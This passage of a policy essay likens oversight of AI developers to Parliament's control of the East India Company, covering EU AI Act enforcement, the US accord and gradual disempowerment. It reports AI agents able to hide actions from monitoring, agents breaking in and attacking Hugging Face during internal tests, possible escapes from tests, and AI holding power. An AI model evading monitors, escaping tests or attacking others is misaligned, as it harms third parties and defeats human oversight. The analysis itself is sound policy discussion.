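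A pause also depends on somebody noticing a reason for it. METR and Redwood Research reported on 22 October that they had found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems earlier in the year. One could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI says it has patched every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood have not checked the repairs.

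### Laws without an expiry date

When the Company's twenty-year charter was about to expire, its directors had to persuade Parliament to act. An AI developer is an ordinary corporation whose right to exist does not expire, so political delay works in its favor, and it only has to persuade legislators to do nothing when it dislikes a proposed law.

The nearest equivalent to the power over the charter is probably in Brussels. The European Union's AI Act is a law that sets obligations for companies offering AI models in Europe. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission, the EU's executive, has been able to enforce the obligations that apply to the most advanced models. It can:

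- demand information, or access to a model so that it can test it
- require the developer to reduce a risk
- fine the developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover
- restrict a model's sale, or have it withdrawn or recalled

A developer with a turnover of $50 billion could therefore face a fine of up to $1.5 billion, which it might treat as a cost of doing business. Losing the European market would hurt it more, but it could still train and use the same model in California, whereas Parliament could pass laws governing the Company itself.

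The Commission has so far used the mildest of these powers. It sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. In October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported on the Commission's response to the agents' attacks. Other outlets described that response as an investigation. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) reports that the Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions on 6 November, about how many incidents there had been and which had happened in Europe. The commissioner responsible, Henna Virkkunen, was more careful that month than those outlets had been, saying that requests for information always come first and that investigations are also possible.

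She also admitted that the Commission had learned of some incidents from the press, and that companies themselves sometimes do not know what their agents are doing. The East India Company's directors faced similar problems. Ministers in the 1770s had the right to read the directors' letters from India, but could not learn from them what the Company's servants had left out.

It is not yet clear how far the Act reaches. The break-ins of June and July happened during internal tests, and some lawyers argue that the law covers only models already on the market. A Commission official quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* said that the Commission will not apply the rules to the tests themselves, but that they take effect if a model escapes from a test and affects the European market. On that reading, the Commission can act only after an escape.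 It may also have too few staff. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain, which found the planned budget and staffing inadequate and recommended at least 160 people for this work by 2030.

The United States, where most of the leading developers are, has chosen to persuade them. On 29 September the President and the leaders of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of commitments on internal controls and audits. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies over regulating them. The accord is voluntary, and the executive order issued the same day imposes no duties on private companies, according to Arnold & Porter's *What’s In A Name?*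 (2026). The law firm adds that such commitments can gradually shape what people regard as reasonable conduct, even for companies that did not sign.

After a meeting on 3 December, the White House announced deadlines for the companies that signed the accord. They would hire outside auditors by the end of the year and have minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) also reports that each company "will aim to" have an independent committee of its board review its compliance by then. If a company misses these dates, the government cannot fine it for breaking the accord. North's ministry got more from the East India Company in 1773 because it was lending the Company money.

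### Money, land and electricity

AI developers mostly raise their money from investors, so they do not need a government loan like the one Lord North's government gave the East India Company. This could change if the investment boom ended and a developer that the government relied on faced bankruptcy. Officials could then make a rescue depend on conditions that the developer had resisted for years.

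The events of 1773 also show how such a rescue can go wrong. Once the government had lent the Company money, it had a reason to help the Company earn enough to repay it, which led to the Tea Act. A government that bailed out an AI developer might likewise relax safety rules to protect its loan.

Developers now need sites for their computers, which gives local governments an influence that Parliament's opponents in Calcutta never had. Opposition in American towns and states blocked or delayed at least 75 data-centre projects, worth about $130 billion, in the first three months of 2026. The Economic Security Project counts more than 800 organised groups in 49 states. Maine's legislature voted to suspend new building across the state, though a veto stopped it, and New York's legislature sent a similar bill to the governor.

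But developers can still finish a delayed project, or build elsewhere. Residents who object to noise, water use and electricity bills may drop their opposition if the company compensates them. Their campaign can slow the growth of AI in general, but it gives them no say in what any particular system does.

### Rivals and critics

Merchants who wanted to trade with India helped end the Company's monopoly in 1813. They had no wish to free India. Opening the trade weakened the Company and let more British firms sell to Indians, who still had no vote. Breaking up an AI monopoly could similarly leave several powerful firms in place of one and the public no better represented.

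Critics of AI developers are probably better placed than the Company's critics were. The Company's critics in London depended on its own letters and on witnesses who had taken months to get home. Hugging Face could publish an account of the attack on it within days. Trade groups also soon complained about the official response. Tech Policy Press' *Brussels gains new AI Act enforcement powers as autonomous AI tests regulators* quotes the Digital SME Alliance, which represents small European technology companies, describing Europe's first reaction as "silence".

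Voters' concerns about AI and data centres helped the Democrats win both chambers of Congress in November, according to a Financial Times report summarised in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). That may make American legislation more likely, although the new Congress has yet to meet and the President can veto its bills.

### The case that it could be permanent

Kulveit and colleagues argue that a gradual loss of human influence to AI could become "effectively irreversible", because each remedy relies on something that AI will have weakened. For example, people might vote to protect their wages, but the firms that had replaced them with AI could outspend them in politics.

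"Gradual Disempowerment" distinguishes relative from absolute disempowerment. In the relative stage, people may be richer than ever while their share of economic decisions shrinks. In the absolute stage, AI systems outbid people for land, energy and raw materials, until people struggle to afford necessities even as the economy grows.

The Company's history makes this more worrying, because Parliament's two best opportunities to intervene came when the Company ran out of money in 1772 and when its army mutinied in 1857. If the Company had been solvent and its sepoys content, ministers would have had much less reason to act and much less leverage. During relative disempowerment there might be no bankruptcy or mutiny, because the economy would be doing well and the people losing influence might feel they were benefiting.

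British rule in India ended after 182 years for reasons that might not apply to an AI. A world war had exhausted Britain, it could no longer count on the Indian soldiers and officials who ran the country for it, and many of its own voters did not think the empire was worth keeping. An AI that did not tire, needed no human soldiers or officials, and had no voters to answer to could presumably hold power for longer.

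However, the argument holds only if AI replaces people almost everywhere, including in the power stations and chip factories it now depends on. Until then, people could still reverse the process, and because it is gradual, they would have years to do so. But every harsh regime so far has relied on people, so we cannot learn from history how hard it would be to remove one that didn't.

### The case that governments would act sooner

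Parliament took eight years to pass its first Act about the Company's rule in Bengal. European law already required AI developers to manage serious risks and report incidents before OpenAI's agents attacked anyone, and the European Commission's power to fine developers began twenty days after the attack on Hugging Face ended. Regulators can also learn of an incident within days, as they did with the attack on Hugging Face, while news from Bengal took months to reach Britain.

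Governments also have more reason to care than Parliament did, since an AI that went wrong would do much of its damage in their own countries. AI regulators can learn from the history of the East India Company, whereas Parliament had no earlier example to draw on.

For these reasons, governments will probably act earlier than Parliament did, but they may still act too late, because AI also develops much faster than the Company did. The Commission sent its questions on 6 November, 116 days after the July attack ended. Andon Labs estimates that Western models lead Chinese ones by slightly less than that, so Chinese models could make up the whole lead in the time the Commission took to send its questions.

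Early regulation also failed to stop the Company, which conquered most of its territory after Parliament had begun to regulate it. The Act of 1784 banned schemes of conquest and gave ministers the means to enforce the ban. But over the next seventy years ministers let most of the conquests stand, and approved some in advance, because Britain gained from them.
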